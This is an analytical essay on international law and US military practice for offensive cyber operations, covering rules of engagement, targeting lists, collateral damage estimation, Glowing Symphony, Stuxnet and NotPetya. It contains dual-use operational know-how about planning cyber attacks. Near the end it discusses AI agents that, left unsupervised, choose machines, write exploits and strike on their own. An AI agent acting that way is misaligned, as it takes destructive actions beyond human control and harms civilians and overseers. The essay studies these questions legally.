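Whether an operation "damages" a machine by merely stopping it from working is less clear. Most of the Manual's experts thought it did if physical parts would have to be replaced, and some would have included reinstalling the operating system. France's test is broader and is met when the target can no longer provide its service and the adversary has to do something to restore it, such as repair equipment or reinstall a network. Slovenia accepts that loss of function can be enough if the effects are "sufficiently devastating," and the UK Government compares the effects with those of conventional attacks but doesn't settle the point.

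If the ransomware gang's server belonged to an enemy army, flooding its connection for a week would probably not be an attack under the French test, because service would return when the flood stopped. Erasing the server's operating system would be an attack, because somebody would have to reinstall it. The test is fairly easy to apply after an operation, but a planner has to predict beforehand whether the target will restart properly, and old industrial equipment sometimes doesn't.

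A broad definition of "attack" protects civilians better because it brings more operations under the strictest rules. France nonetheless says that most of its wartime cyber operations fall below the threshold, since they mainly gather information or jam propaganda. Those operations must still follow the law's general principles.

### Whether data can be a protected object

The law forbids attacks on civilian objects, but most of the Manual's experts thought data was not an object because it is intangible. Slovenia agrees in its 2026 position, but considers data protected if tampering with it would foreseeably injure people or damage things. It also forbids manipulating data in ways that endanger medical services. France protects data more broadly, applying the principle of distinction to content such as civilian, bank and medical data.

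An army could delete an enemy country's land registry without damaging any building or computer, and for years nobody could prove who owns a house. On the narrow view, this may not count as an attack on a civilian object, which seems hard to reconcile with the law's purpose of sparing civilians. The French view avoids that result. But if all data were an object, changing a single line on an enemy government's website might count as damage, and governments would need some threshold to exclude trivial cases. ComplexDiscovery reports that several NATO members want to consider the question further.

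### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

If an operation is an attack, its planners must direct it only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage. A server used by both an army and a hospital can therefore be a lawful target, but the harm to the hospital still counts under the next rule.

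When nobody can tell whether a normally civilian system serves a military purpose, France presumes it is civilian. The Tallinn Manual calls for a careful assessment before anyone concludes that the system serves a military purpose. The French presumption is easier to follow because an operator who finds an unidentified server has a default answer, but it also means operators will leave more lawful targets alone.

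Under Rule 113, planners must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must count foreseeable indirect harm, such as damage to equipment that the targeted computer controls. Militaries have methods for estimating the harm, but no method can settle how many hours without power would be excessive compared with the advantage of disabling a radar, because that requires a judgment about the value of two very different things.

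Rules 114 to 120 require planners to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. France suggests building some precautions into the software, for example by making it activate only on a network that operators have already identified and by giving it an expiry time. France considers it unlawful to use malware that spreads uncontrollably and is therefore likely to seriously damage critical civilian systems.

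The UK Government says that commanders must decide based on their assessment of the information reasonably available at the time. They don't break the law merely because their target turns out to have supplied a hospital through a hidden connection, but the UK also says that the complexity of a cyber operation doesn't justify giving civilians less protection. In practice, how well these rules protect civilians depends largely on the quality of the reconnaissance. France describes long planning and mapping of the enemy's network before an attack.

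The table separates what people can observe from what they must predict or judge:

| Test | What people can observe | What they must predict or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty (Rule 4) | Whether they entered a machine and, with luck, where it is | How much harm is enough |
| Intervention (Rule 66) | Which government function the system supports | Whether the effect would be coercive |
| Use of force (Rules 68 and 69) | Physical damage, once it has happened | The likely scale of harm and its closest conventional equivalent |
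| Countermeasures (Rules 20 to 25) | Whether they can reverse the effect | Which state broke the law first, and what response is proportionate |
| Attack (Rule 92) | Whether the system needs repair afterwards | What harm to expect beforehand |
| Distinction (Rules 93 to 102) | Who uses the system now | Its future military use and the advantage of disabling it |
| Proportionality (Rule 113) | Some of the civilian services that depend on the target | Total civilian harm, and whether it is excessive |
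| Precautions (Rules 114 to 120) | Whether someone made the required checks | Which further checks are feasible |

The observations in the middle column are often uncertain too. More reconnaissance can improve them, but an operator cannot learn from it how much civilian harm is excessive.

### Civilians who take part

Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and many could now do so from home. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) reports that the IT Army of Ukraine, which posts targets on Telegram for volunteers to attack, had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion. Most subscribers presumably never attacked anything, and reading a list of targets is not direct participation.

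In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross set out three conditions for an act to count as direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected objects. It must cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. "Directly" means in one causal step, or as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. A person who guides a drone to its target therefore participates directly, while a worker in the drone factory generally does not.

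It is less clear whether writing hacking tools counts as direct participation in hostilities. France lists developing software specifically for a hostile act as an example. Under Rule 97, the Manual's experts disagreed about whether someone participates directly by supplying malware knowing that others will use it in an attack. They also disagreed about whether a person who hacks repeatedly loses protection for the whole period or only during each operation.

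This affects the contractors whom the US Senate's defense bill would let carry out "cyber access operations." If they broke into an enemy's air defense network during a war so that the military could disable it, they would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities, even if soldiers sent the final command. The enemy could then lawfully attack them. France expects such targeting to remain rare because it is hard to identify who is behind a cyberattack, but a contractor at a known company office may be easier to find than a volunteer in an apartment. Slovenia says civilians who take part should be told how doing so affects their legal status.

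Saito and colleagues argue that the test of direct causation fails when AI agents carry out an operation. They imagine an activist who tells a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then leaves them unsupervised. The agents choose the machines, write the code and decide when to strike. Many steps separate the activist's instruction from the harm, and no other person is involved whose conduct could connect the two. They distinguish this from a mine, which also acts after its owner has left, because the owner has already fixed how the mine will respond. They conclude that the law would by default treat the activist like a weapons manufacturer. An activist who approved each of the agents' commands could be a lawful target, while one who launched the agents and left them to run would stay protected.

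A court might well resist such an odd result, since choosing an enemy target and launching a weapon at it is close to the ordinary meaning of taking part. The example is also less extreme than Saito and colleagues suggest. They rank instructions on a five-level scale, from a complete plan to a bare objective, and put the activist at the fifth level. But the activist names a particular organization as the target, which looks more like the fourth level, where they think the existing tests still work. Their argument is more convincing for an activist who gives the agent only a broad aim, such as weakening the Russian army's supply lines, and lets it decide whom to attack.

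## How do rules of engagement turn an approval into orders?

An operator inside a foreign network has no time to apply the law of proportionality before entering each command, and a signed approval rarely covers what to do on finding an unexpected machine. Armed forces therefore put the most important limits in rules of engagement, while a separate order assigns the task.

Governments usually keep the rules for real operations secret, which makes them hard to teach because officers from different countries can't discuss their own rules on a course. Four current and former officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States therefore wrote the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a public menu of numbered measures that any country can adapt. The US Naval War College later published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* for much the same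 purpose. The Department of Defense (2023) has also released a redacted copy of the American standing rules, which date from 2005. Army lawyers were still teaching that version in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020).

### Why the rules are narrower than the law

Rules of engagement combine law, government policy and military needs. Policy can't permit what the law forbids, but a government or commander can set limits as strict as they like. The law of war forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, for example, but a commander may forbid attacks that would foreseeably cause any civilian harm. A commander may also order a team to disable a target without destroying it, which could mean blocking a server's connection for a week while leaving its disks alone. Limits may also have a purely military reason, such as protecting a source of intelligence.

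A rule's wording can also make it stricter than it sounds. Cole and colleagues define a "computer network attack" as using a network to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information or computers. This is close to a "cyber effects operation" in American policy, and much broader than an attack under the law of war. A rule against computer network attacks would therefore forbid even briefly flooding a server.

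### What silence means

The American standing rules apply to military operations outside US territory until someone rescinds them. They set out basic policy and the right of self-defense, and commanders add supplemental measures for a particular mission. Some of these measures list actions that need the Secretary of Defense's approval, which regional and other senior commanders request through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Others let commanders limit their own authority. Commanders who tighten rules the secretary has approved must report this, presumably because a force that is too cautious can fail at its mission.

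The standing rules have separate appendices of supplemental measures for operations at sea, in the air, on land and in space, but none for cyberspace. They do have an enclosure on information operations, a category in which Cole and colleagues include hacking. In October 2011 the head of Cyber Command told reporters that the Joint Staff was still reviewing doctrine on when the military could go on the offensive against cyber threats, according to *Doctrine to Establish Rules of Engagement Against Cyber Attacks* (2011).

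The two public models treat silence in opposite ways. The Department of Defense designed its standing rules to be permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or a measure restricts it. In the Sanremo system, a commander has no authority to do anything the rules leave out, apart from self-defense. (American rules for operations at home are also closer to this.)

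Suppose the team pursuing the ransomware gang finds the hosting company's administration console, and its rules do not mention third parties' machines. The team may not enter under the Sanremo approach, but under the American approach it could argue that using the console is a lawful tactic for carrying out an approved mission. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because offensive cyber missions need their own orders, which may contain unpublished restrictions. But when nobody can foresee the route, the Sanremo approach seems safer, though the team would have to request permission more often.

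### Filling in the blanks

Cole and colleagues provide four measures for computer operations. The first, 131 A, bans computer network attacks. The second, 131 B, permits them but leaves blanks for the drafter to fill in. Here is how someone might complete it for the ransomware case:

| Blank in measure 131 B | Examples in the handbook | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who must authorize the attack | None | The force commander |
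| Effect | Destroy, degrade, disrupt or deny | Disrupt |
| Target system | Information, or the computers and networks themselves | The extortion website on the named server |
| Whose system | Governmental, commercial or military | The named gang's |

The completed rule allows the team to disrupt the gang's extortion website once the force commander agrees. It is fairly clear, but the measure has no blank for the route, the method or the length of the disruption. The handbook's measure on interfering with a satellite's communications has a blank for duration, so its drafters evidently thought such a limit could be useful. They also left spare numbers for new rules, and one could be used to permit entry into the hosting company's systems only to reach the named server, and to set an end date.

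Measure 131 D permits computer network exploitation, which covers collecting data and preparing for later operations. It also has a blank for the target. If the drafter names only the gang's server, the team still has no permission to enter the console on the way.

Measure 131 C permits "active computer network defence" in response to unauthorized activity inside friendly networks, but does not specify where the defenders may act. One team could read it as permission to remove the intruder from the network, and another as permission to follow the intruder back to a server abroad. If someone noticed the ambiguity in time, adding a short clause would remove it.

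Every set of rules of engagement must include certain rules, including those on self-defense, warnings and carrying weapons. These are relevant to hackers because some work in the field rather than at desks. DefenseScoop reported that the restricted 2022 edition of American doctrine defines "expeditionary cyberspace operations" as those that require cyber forces to deploy physically.

A commander can also include a rule in the order but withhold its use until a named officer activates it, either for one case or for a set period, area or mission. For the hosting company's console, planners could write a rule on third-party infrastructure in advance and reserve its use to the force commander. When the team found the console, the commander would only have to decide whether to activate the rule.

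If no existing rule fits, a commander sends a formatted request explaining why a new one is needed and what will happen without it. In the handbook's example, a fictional naval force enforcing sanctions requests one rule letting it use force against anyone interfering with its mission and a second letting it enter another country's waters to disrupt smuggling. Its superior grants the first and refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending, which the officers at sea might not know about.

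The model reply also contains an error. Its opening paragraph authorizes rule 20 C, but the reply then sets out rule 20 D. A reader can tell that 20 D was meant because each message repeats every rule in force, and 20 C was already on the list.

### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Forces do not normally need mission approval to defend themselves. Under the American rules, a unit commander has a right and a duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Corn explains in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the standing rules cover self-defense at the national, unit and individual levels. Cole and colleagues define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force. A commander needs signs of both capability and intention to find hostile intent.

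A ship's captain can look for such signs. An approaching aircraft may fly an attack profile or point its targeting radar at the ship. The captain can radio a question, issue a warning, change course to see whether the aircraft follows, or fire a warning shot. Cole and colleagues caution that even then, no checklist can prove hostile intent. They expect the judgment to be harder in cyberspace, where operations often do no physical damage. They suggest considering severity, immediacy, directness and effects.

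Defenders can learn little from an intruder's capability, because a spy with an administrator's password is as capable as a saboteur, and their intentions may look the same for months. It is also hard to call a threat imminent when planted code could run tonight, in five years or never. Most of the captain's tests work badly here too. If the defenders warn the intruder, they reveal that they have noticed the intrusion and may lose their chance to learn more. They could close one stolen account and see whether the intruder comes back through another, but a determined spy would also come back.

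A hostile act is easier to recognize once it has caused damage. Even then, the defenders may see only that the commands came from a dental practice in Belgium, whose owner does not know the computer has been hijacked. Stealing files, even valuable ones, is not normally a use of force.

Cole and colleagues also allow force in self-defense only when peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. Network defenders can often block the connection or unplug the machine instead, which weakens most arguments for hacking back in self-defense. The argument is probably strongest for a system that nobody can safely switch off, such as one controlling aircraft or life support. Some of the Sanremo measures permit force to protect property if damaging it would imminently threaten lives, and the same reasoning could apply to such a system.

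Even then, the defenders would have to decide how far to pursue the attacker. Self-defense includes pursuing forces that still show hostile intent, unless the rules limit pursuit. At sea the pursuer follows the attacker's own ship, but in a network the pursuit may pass through several innocent people's computers. So it makes sense to write explicit mission rules for operations in foreign networks rather than stretch self-defense to cover them.

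### Before entering gray cyberspace

American doctrine calls cyberspace gray if it is neither friendly nor under an adversary's control. The Department of Defense defines control narrowly, as the ability to direct a system's operations to the exclusion of others. A hospital server therefore stays gray even if Russian hackers have hidden access to it. *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022) gives examples such as a personal phone, a coffee shop's free Wi-Fi and telephone companies in countries that an operation isn't targeting. It considers most civilian servers gray, and notes that operators may need gray systems to reach intermediate points on the way to a target.

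Davis and Biller warn military lawyers that "stateless maneuver space" does not exist, although Cole and colleagues described cyberspace in 2009 as "beyond the jurisdiction of any single nation".

Before entering a gray machine, a team should try to find out where the hardware is, because lawyers start from its location when deciding which law applies. The lawyers also need to know where the operation starts, what it passes through and where it will take effect. The team needs an order that covers entry and must check for friendly operations on the same machine. The Department of Defense warns that American forces and an adversary can occupy the same system without either knowing about the other.

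Gray cyberspace can become blue, or friendly, if the network's owner consents and the right American agency approves. This would be the cleanest solution for the hosting company's console. But the company might warn its customer, or a friend of the gang might work there, so planners will often prefer not to ask for consent.

The colors are less helpful when several parties have an interest in the same machine. Davis and Biller imagine a terrorist group that threatens American troops in the Middle East and rents commercial servers in Zimbabwe. The group may control its rented server, but a company owns the equipment and Zimbabwe has authority over its territory. Davis and Biller leave open whose interests should prevail.

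In an armed conflict, every set of Sanremo rules must also include a rule on neutrals. The strictest version forbids interfering with their activities. The examples in the other versions concern ships and aircraft, so a drafter would have to specify whether secretly logging in to a neutral company's server counts as interference.

### When to ask, and whom

Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but can't authorize anyone to exceed them. Cole and colleagues instruct a commander to seek clarification immediately if a rule seems unclear or insufficient. Their checklist for attacks, part of the wider process of listing and approving targets, ends with a duty to keep watching and reassess if circumstances change. *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (Hillebrand and Ault, 2023) takes from the 2022 American doctrine a similar demand for "constant vigilance" once an operation has started.

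The team in the ransomware case therefore has reason to ask if it discovers the console, since a reserved rule might cover it. If it discovers that the gang's server also routes ambulance calls, it has reason to stop first and then ask, because the commander approved the disruption without knowing this. Discoveries that seem minor are harder to handle, because an operator who asks about every unfamiliar account will get very little done and may lose access while waiting.

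The legal adviser helps write the rules, but operations staff usually lead the drafting and the commander decides. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* tells Army lawyers that they must understand weapons and military planning, and that operators must learn the legal limits, so that both "speak the same language". The Air Force primer tells lawyers in its introduction that their clients will be fluent in the technical terms but will not always see their legal relevance, and that many of the problems will have no precedent.

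The adviser asks some questions that most operators would not think of. If an operation would take down foreign propaganda, American lawyers consider freedom of speech, including whether it targets the foreign actors or the information itself. Davis and Biller also advise that the American law against computer fraud does not restrict properly authorized military operations.

The legal adviser depends on what the operators report. If they call the console part of the gang's infrastructure, the adviser may approve entry without learning that other customers rely on it. An adviser who knows enough to ask who else logs in to the console is far more useful than one who knows only the rules.

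### What is left to training

Soldiers often carry a card that summarizes their rules. The Sanremo models include the warning to shout before firing and a reminder to use no more force than necessary. Cole and colleagues insist that the cards are not a substitute for training, and recommend practicing with realistic scenarios. They also treat how forces apply an approved rule as a matter of "command judgment".

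Hackers need this kind of judgment at least as much. An experienced operator knows that an aggressive scan can crash an old industrial controller, and becomes suspicious when a supposedly unused backup server is busy at three in the morning. Few drafters would think to put either point in the rules. A program could check whether a server's address is on an approved list, but suspecting that the list is out of date takes some experience. Instructors can build such cases into exercises, but only those they have met or heard about from other teams.

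## How are targets listed and side effects estimated?

Before an American team may disrupt a foreign server, analysts must establish what the server does for the adversary, and commanders and lawyers must agree that it is a lawful target. The military developed this targeting procedure largely for things it might bomb, along with a method for estimating how many civilians a bomb would hurt. The targeting procedure suits computers fairly well, but the estimation method does not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction they have since replaced, that they had no joint method for estimating collateral damage from cyber operations.

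### From candidate to target

The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing by its lawyers, divides targeting into six phases. A commander sets objectives, and the staff looks for targets that would help achieve them and compares ways of engaging each one. The commander chooses and assigns forces, which plan and carry out the operation. Finally, the staff assesses the results, and the cycle begins again.

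Most checks on a target happen while the staff is developing it. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) explains, with an example from a Pentagon manual, that a target must perform a function for the adversary. In the example, a front company that ships weapons for a terrorist network would be a target, while the network itself is the adversary and not a target. Analysts keep a folder on each candidate target, recording its identity, location and function, and what they expect to happen if the adversary loses it.

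Intelligence agencies then vet the folder by checking the facts and voting. The manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), contains a sample folder for an imaginary communications relay station that serves both an air force and civilians. The analysts predict that losing the station would cut the country's early warning capability by 15 percent, and that mobile radars could fill the gap within 7 to 10 days. In the sample vote, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agree and the NSA abstains. The agency responsible for maps and imagery also agrees, but points out that an "Unidentified Area" on the picture is a recreation area, where civilians may be present, and should be listed among the collateral concerns.

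Vetting establishes only that the intelligence is sound. Commanders and lawyers must still validate the target by confirming that engaging it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The folder records who validated the target and when.

A validated target goes on the joint target list or the restricted target list. Restricted targets are lawful, but commanders may engage them only in certain ways or with someone's approval, perhaps because an intelligence agency is still using them. A separate no-strike list contains protected objects such as hospitals, schools, embassies and dams. Staff must compare the lists whenever one changes, and check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can remove an entry from the no-strike list, but forces under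 fire from a protected building may respond before the building is removed from the list.

### Why the route may be on no list

The 2016 manual recognizes "virtual" targets, such as websites, online personas, applications and financial accounts, according to a passage quoted by Motherboard, a technology news site. Analysts have to decide whether each one is a separate target or part of another. In the ransomware case, they could list the server, the extortion website it hosts, or the account the gang uses to manage the website.

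The way a list identifies a target affects how long the entry stays accurate. If the gang gives up its rented server, the hosting company may rent it to a dentist, and an entry that gives the server's network address would then identify the dentist's machine as the target. An entry for the website would still be correct after the gang moved the site to another server. An entry for a function, such as "the gang's payment system", would stay accurate longest, but somebody would have to recognize the system each time it reappeared.

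None of these entries covers the hosting company's administration console. The console serves the gang just as it serves every other customer, so it is hard to call it a target. It can't be on the restricted list either, because that list contains only valid targets. It would be on the no-strike list only if an analyst had connected it with a protected function. The machines along an access path may therefore be missing from all three lists. The lists' designers had less reason to worry about this with bombers, because a bomber doesn't alter the air it flies through. In a cyber operation, an operator who finds no match on the no-strike list has learned very little.

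The Department of Defense requires its forces to coordinate with the intelligence agencies on all efforts to gain access. That coordination should show whether another agency is using the console, but it may not show whether a clinic depends on it.

Computer networks can go on the no-strike list if they support something protected, such as a hospital or a water system. In 2015, however, the main database was built around facilities with geographic coordinates. Analysts could enter virtual objects by hand until the Joint Chiefs of Staff had standard procedures for them. They ranked protected facilities by sensitivity but had no criteria for ranking protected networks. A hospital may stay at one address for decades, while its patient records may be stored in a commercial data center abroad and moved to another without the hospital noticing.

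### How planners estimate the harm from a bomb

The method for conventional weapons starts with five questions. Have we identified the target? Is anything protected within range of the weapon? Could another weapon or method avoid the harm and still achieve the attack's aim? If not, how many civilians would the attack kill or injure? Is the harm excessive, or should a higher commander decide?

To answer the question about range, analysts draw a circle using the weapon's "collateral effects radius", which is based on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models and includes a margin for missing the aimpoint. If nothing protected is inside the circle, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analysts go to the next level, where they measure more carefully and usually accept more restrictions on the attack.

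| Level | What analysts check | What the attack may require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether anything protected is near the target's outer boundary | No special restriction |
| 2 | Whether anything protected is near the aimpoints, for a general class of weapon | A weapon of that class |
| 3 | The same, for a particular weapon and fuze | That weapon and fuze |
| 4 | Whether the blast would damage nearby buildings | A fuze that detonates the weapon inside the target or underground |
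| 5 | How many civilians the attack would kill or injure | Possibly approval from the president or the Secretary of Defense |

At the first three levels, the radius is the distance at which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, it is the distance at which the blast does less than 1 percent structural damage to a building. At level 5, analysts multiply the affected area by the local population density and a casualty factor. For the imaginary relay station, this gives 13 casualties by day and 20 at night.

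The approver's rank tends to rise with the level, but each operation's rules of engagement set the ranks, and the public documents contain no fixed table of them. The rules could also set a cutoff for expected civilian casualties. A target with an estimate above the cutoff was considered "sensitive", and the Joint Staff said such targets required approval from the president or the Secretary of Defense. The cutoff disappeared from joint doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such numbers were critical because officials had to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable in order to set them. That seems right, although a commander may also come to treat a cutoff as an allowance.

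The chiefs warned commanders that these estimates are not an exact science. The method assumes that the weapon works, and it leaves out passersby and secondary explosions. Even so, two trained analysts with the same photographs should reach similar estimates.

### Why software has no blast radius

Engineers can test a type of bomb on a range and publish a table of how far it throws fragments, because the distance is about the same in any city with similar terrain. The effects of code depend on the systems it reaches, so engineers can't publish a similar table for it. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that a thousand miles may matter less than "the number of links or nodes to the next nearest entity" or similarities in code. A worm that attacks one model of pump controller may skip every other machine in the building and break an identical pump on another continent.

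Planners often don't know which systems depend on the target. The Department of Defense describes effects that cascade down to subordinate systems, sideways to similar ones or up to the systems above, and effects that compound one another. Analysts can easily miss these, as the sample folder shows. In the 2016 manual, the chiefs ask analysts to consider second- and third-order effects on computer networks, power grids and communications. But the sample's entry on collateral damage considerations lists only a nearby mosque, even though the station carries civilian communications for the southern part of the country. To estimate the harm from cutting off those communications, an analyst would have to know who uses the station and what for. The military has tables of population density for many kinds of buildings, but no obvious equivalent for the number of people who rely on a server.

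Digital harm can also come late. If an operation damages a company's backup system, nobody may notice until a disk fails six months later. A planner who promised a week of disruption would have described the intended effect correctly but missed this later harm.

Under public doctrine, commanders should deal with this mostly by asking the same five questions and considering the answers more carefully. They should identify a virtual target by features such as its network address and, if possible, find the physical machine. They can reduce side effects by adjusting the code or its timing, much as they would change a bomb's fuze. The chiefs told regional commands to work with Cyber Command on a repeatable method. Any such method may be in a classified annex, so planners could have better tools than those in the public documents.

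The 2015 instruction is stricter than much legal opinion in one respect, because the chiefs counted harmful results as damage even if they occurred entirely within cyberspace. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought the law did not protect data as an object. A commander following the instruction would have had to consider lost records before deciding whether the law required it. In addition to the estimate, commanders must make a separate legal judgment on proportionality.

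*Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations* proposes a method based on interviews with commanders and fieldwork at military exercises. It classifies effects as military advantage, collateral damage or military disadvantage. The last category is useful because malware can spread back to the attacker's own side or allies, which shrapnel rarely does. The German government wants experts to assess possible indiscriminate effects throughout mission planning. But commanders may not have these experts when they most need them. *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* predicts that a large war would leave much less opportunity for coordination and legal support than recent conflicts did.

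### What an attack costs in intelligence

Before acting in foreign networks, the military must assess "to the maximum extent practicable" what intelligence it would gain or lose, because an attack can cut off another agency's source. If the loss would be too great, the commander can look for another way to reach the objective, or wait.

The intelligence agencies are responsible for raising these concerns during vetting. For the imaginary relay station, the folder records that nobody submitted any. A real agency with secret access to a server may hesitate to disclose it in a folder that many people can open, and the officer who votes may not know about it. An empty entry is therefore only moderately reassuring. The Department of Defense notes that the assessment is harder because so many other agencies and foreign partners work in cyberspace.

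The attack may also end the access that made it possible. A gang that loses its server will probably investigate how the intruders got in, and it may then fix the same vulnerability on machines that an ally is still monitoring. Deconfliction has to cover this risk to an ally's access as well as direct interference between two teams.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

In 2016 Cyber Command set out to disrupt the Islamic State's media operation, which relied on computers in several countries, some of them American allies. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) traces the planning through declassified orders that journalists and the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group, obtained under freedom of information law.

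An order of May 2016 created a task force to damage and destroy the Islamic State's networks, computers and phones. The task force had to coordinate with the regional and special operations commands and with an intelligence body whose name is blacked out. Martelle found no limit on where it could pursue the group. By October the planners had a model of how the Islamic State used media and a set of target priorities, but censors removed nearly all the details.

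The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command obtained administrators' passwords, changed them, and deleted material such as battlefield videos. NPR reported in 2019 that the group ran its worldwide distribution through only about ten core accounts and servers, which kept the target list short. Taking over an account is also less likely to harm third parties than wiping the server it is on.

The servers still held other people's data. NPR described months of small missions in which the task force showed it could delete the group's files without disturbing vital data on the same server, such as hospital records. These missions were a sensible substitute for the missing damage tables. Each success was good evidence about that kind of deletion on that kind of server, but weaker evidence about anything else.

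The Washington Post reported that the CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to warn the countries where the servers were, to protect their relationships with those countries, while the Pentagon was more reluctant. The agencies agreed on a notification plan on November 4, but little of it is public beyond signs that Israel and the Netherlands had some role. An intervention by the National Security Council had delayed the operation, and Cyber Command had trouble getting timely permission to attack targets, according to The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal*. The authorization came on November 8.

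Deconfliction continued after that. A checklist required a report to Cyber Command every six hours, except for internal disagreements, changes to the mission and calls from other forces to stop, which presumably could not wait. The final order dropped one point on deconfliction from the September plan but assigned the related tasks in more detail. In December, a month after the authorization, Cyber Command sent a message telling other parts of the military and the intelligence agencies that the operation existed. Most of the message, as Martelle describes it, is a list of people to contact, which is probably what an analyst needs when a website they were monitoring suddenly disappears, though it would have been more useful beforehand. Cyber Command's later assessments also described problems with coordination and deconfliction, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive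 Releases USCYBERCOM documents which shed new light* (2020).

Cyber Command judged that the operation had "successfully contested ISIS in the information domain" by making the group spend time and resources, according to documents quoted in Al Arabiya's *US military declassified documents claim ‘success’ in hacking ISIS* (2020). Some outside evidence supports this. Audrey Alexander of George Washington University tracked English-language extremist activity on Twitter from February 2016 to April 2017. That activity fluctuated until November 2016, then dropped sharply and did not recover. But Iraqi forces had begun to retake Mosul in October, and Twitter was suspending extremist accounts throughout, so the operation may have caused only part of the drop.

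Cyber Command's planners had also expected the operation to copy data from the group's servers, but the command could not manage the terabytes that came back and lacked policies for handling them, according to a press report posted by the National Security Archive. A prior review of gains and losses should probably have checked whether the command could handle that much data. The public accounts mention no harm to the servers' other users, but so much is blacked out that this is only weak evidence that there was none.

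### Stuxnet and NotPetya

In Glowing Symphony, people picked the accounts. Self-spreading malware picks its own next machine, and two well-known cases had very different results.

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Reporters and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the malware traveled on USB drives and through local networks. The security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organizations with a presence in Iran, which suggests the attackers used them as a way in. By late September 2010, Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran and the rest in other countries around the world.

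Yet almost all the known physical damage was at Natanz, where the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. The malware interfered with industrial equipment only if it found particular Siemens controllers running motors at centrifuge speeds. Its makers also limited each infected USB drive to three new infections and set a date in 2012 after which it would stop spreading.

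Before the operation, reviewers could have tested the malware's check for centrifuge equipment on many configurations and concluded that physical harm elsewhere was unlikely. They could also have predicted that self-copying code would probably get out of the plant. They could not have estimated the number of infections with much confidence, because that depended on where strangers carried their USB drives. Nor could they have predicted when someone would find the malware and publish a detailed analysis that other attackers could learn from. They could only have treated discovery as likely and asked whether the operation was still worthwhile.

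NotPetya had no comparable check. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers hid it in a June 2017 update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes. Once inside a company, it spread automatically using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, and scrambled the computers it reached. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the files.

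Multinational companies had connected their offices in Ukraine to the rest of their networks. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx each lost hundreds of millions. The malware also hit hospitals in Pennsylvania and the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

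Even a brief review would have caught the main problem. The hackers chose a route that led to a large share of the businesses in a country, then released destructive code that hit ministries and shipping companies indiscriminately and could not be recalled. Reviewers could not have named the companies or closely estimated the final cost, but they didn't need to do either, or to have a map of Maersk's network, to know that foreign companies pay taxes in Ukraine. It is also quite possible that someone in Moscow foresaw the damage and approved the operation anyway.

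## Which rules cover AI agents, and who answers for them?

The US Army wants AI agents that can find their own way through an adversary's network and disable systems there. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not apply to such agents, because it excludes cyberspace. Other rules still apply, including the law of war and each operation's own mandate, but most were written on the assumption that a person would carry out the operation.

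### What the US military is building

Army Cyber Command described the agents planned for a program code-named ECHOTRIBBLE in documents for potential contractors, as Biddle reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026). The agents would be "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets." The second phrase could mean that a person picks the target and the agent only has to find it, or that the agent does both. The Sanremo handbook has officers choose among destroying, degrading, disrupting and denying, and "neutralizing" could cover any of them. The program is at an early stage, so more exact limits may come later.

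The command's working agents have a more modest job. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) describes Task Force Lexington, a team of about eight to ten people. The command set it up in April to build agents for roles such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By August, the command had 17 agent-based teams searching the Defense Department's own network every day. Agents had also acted as attackers in tests. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that humans still answered for every risk and that the command had not let any agent take risks on its own.

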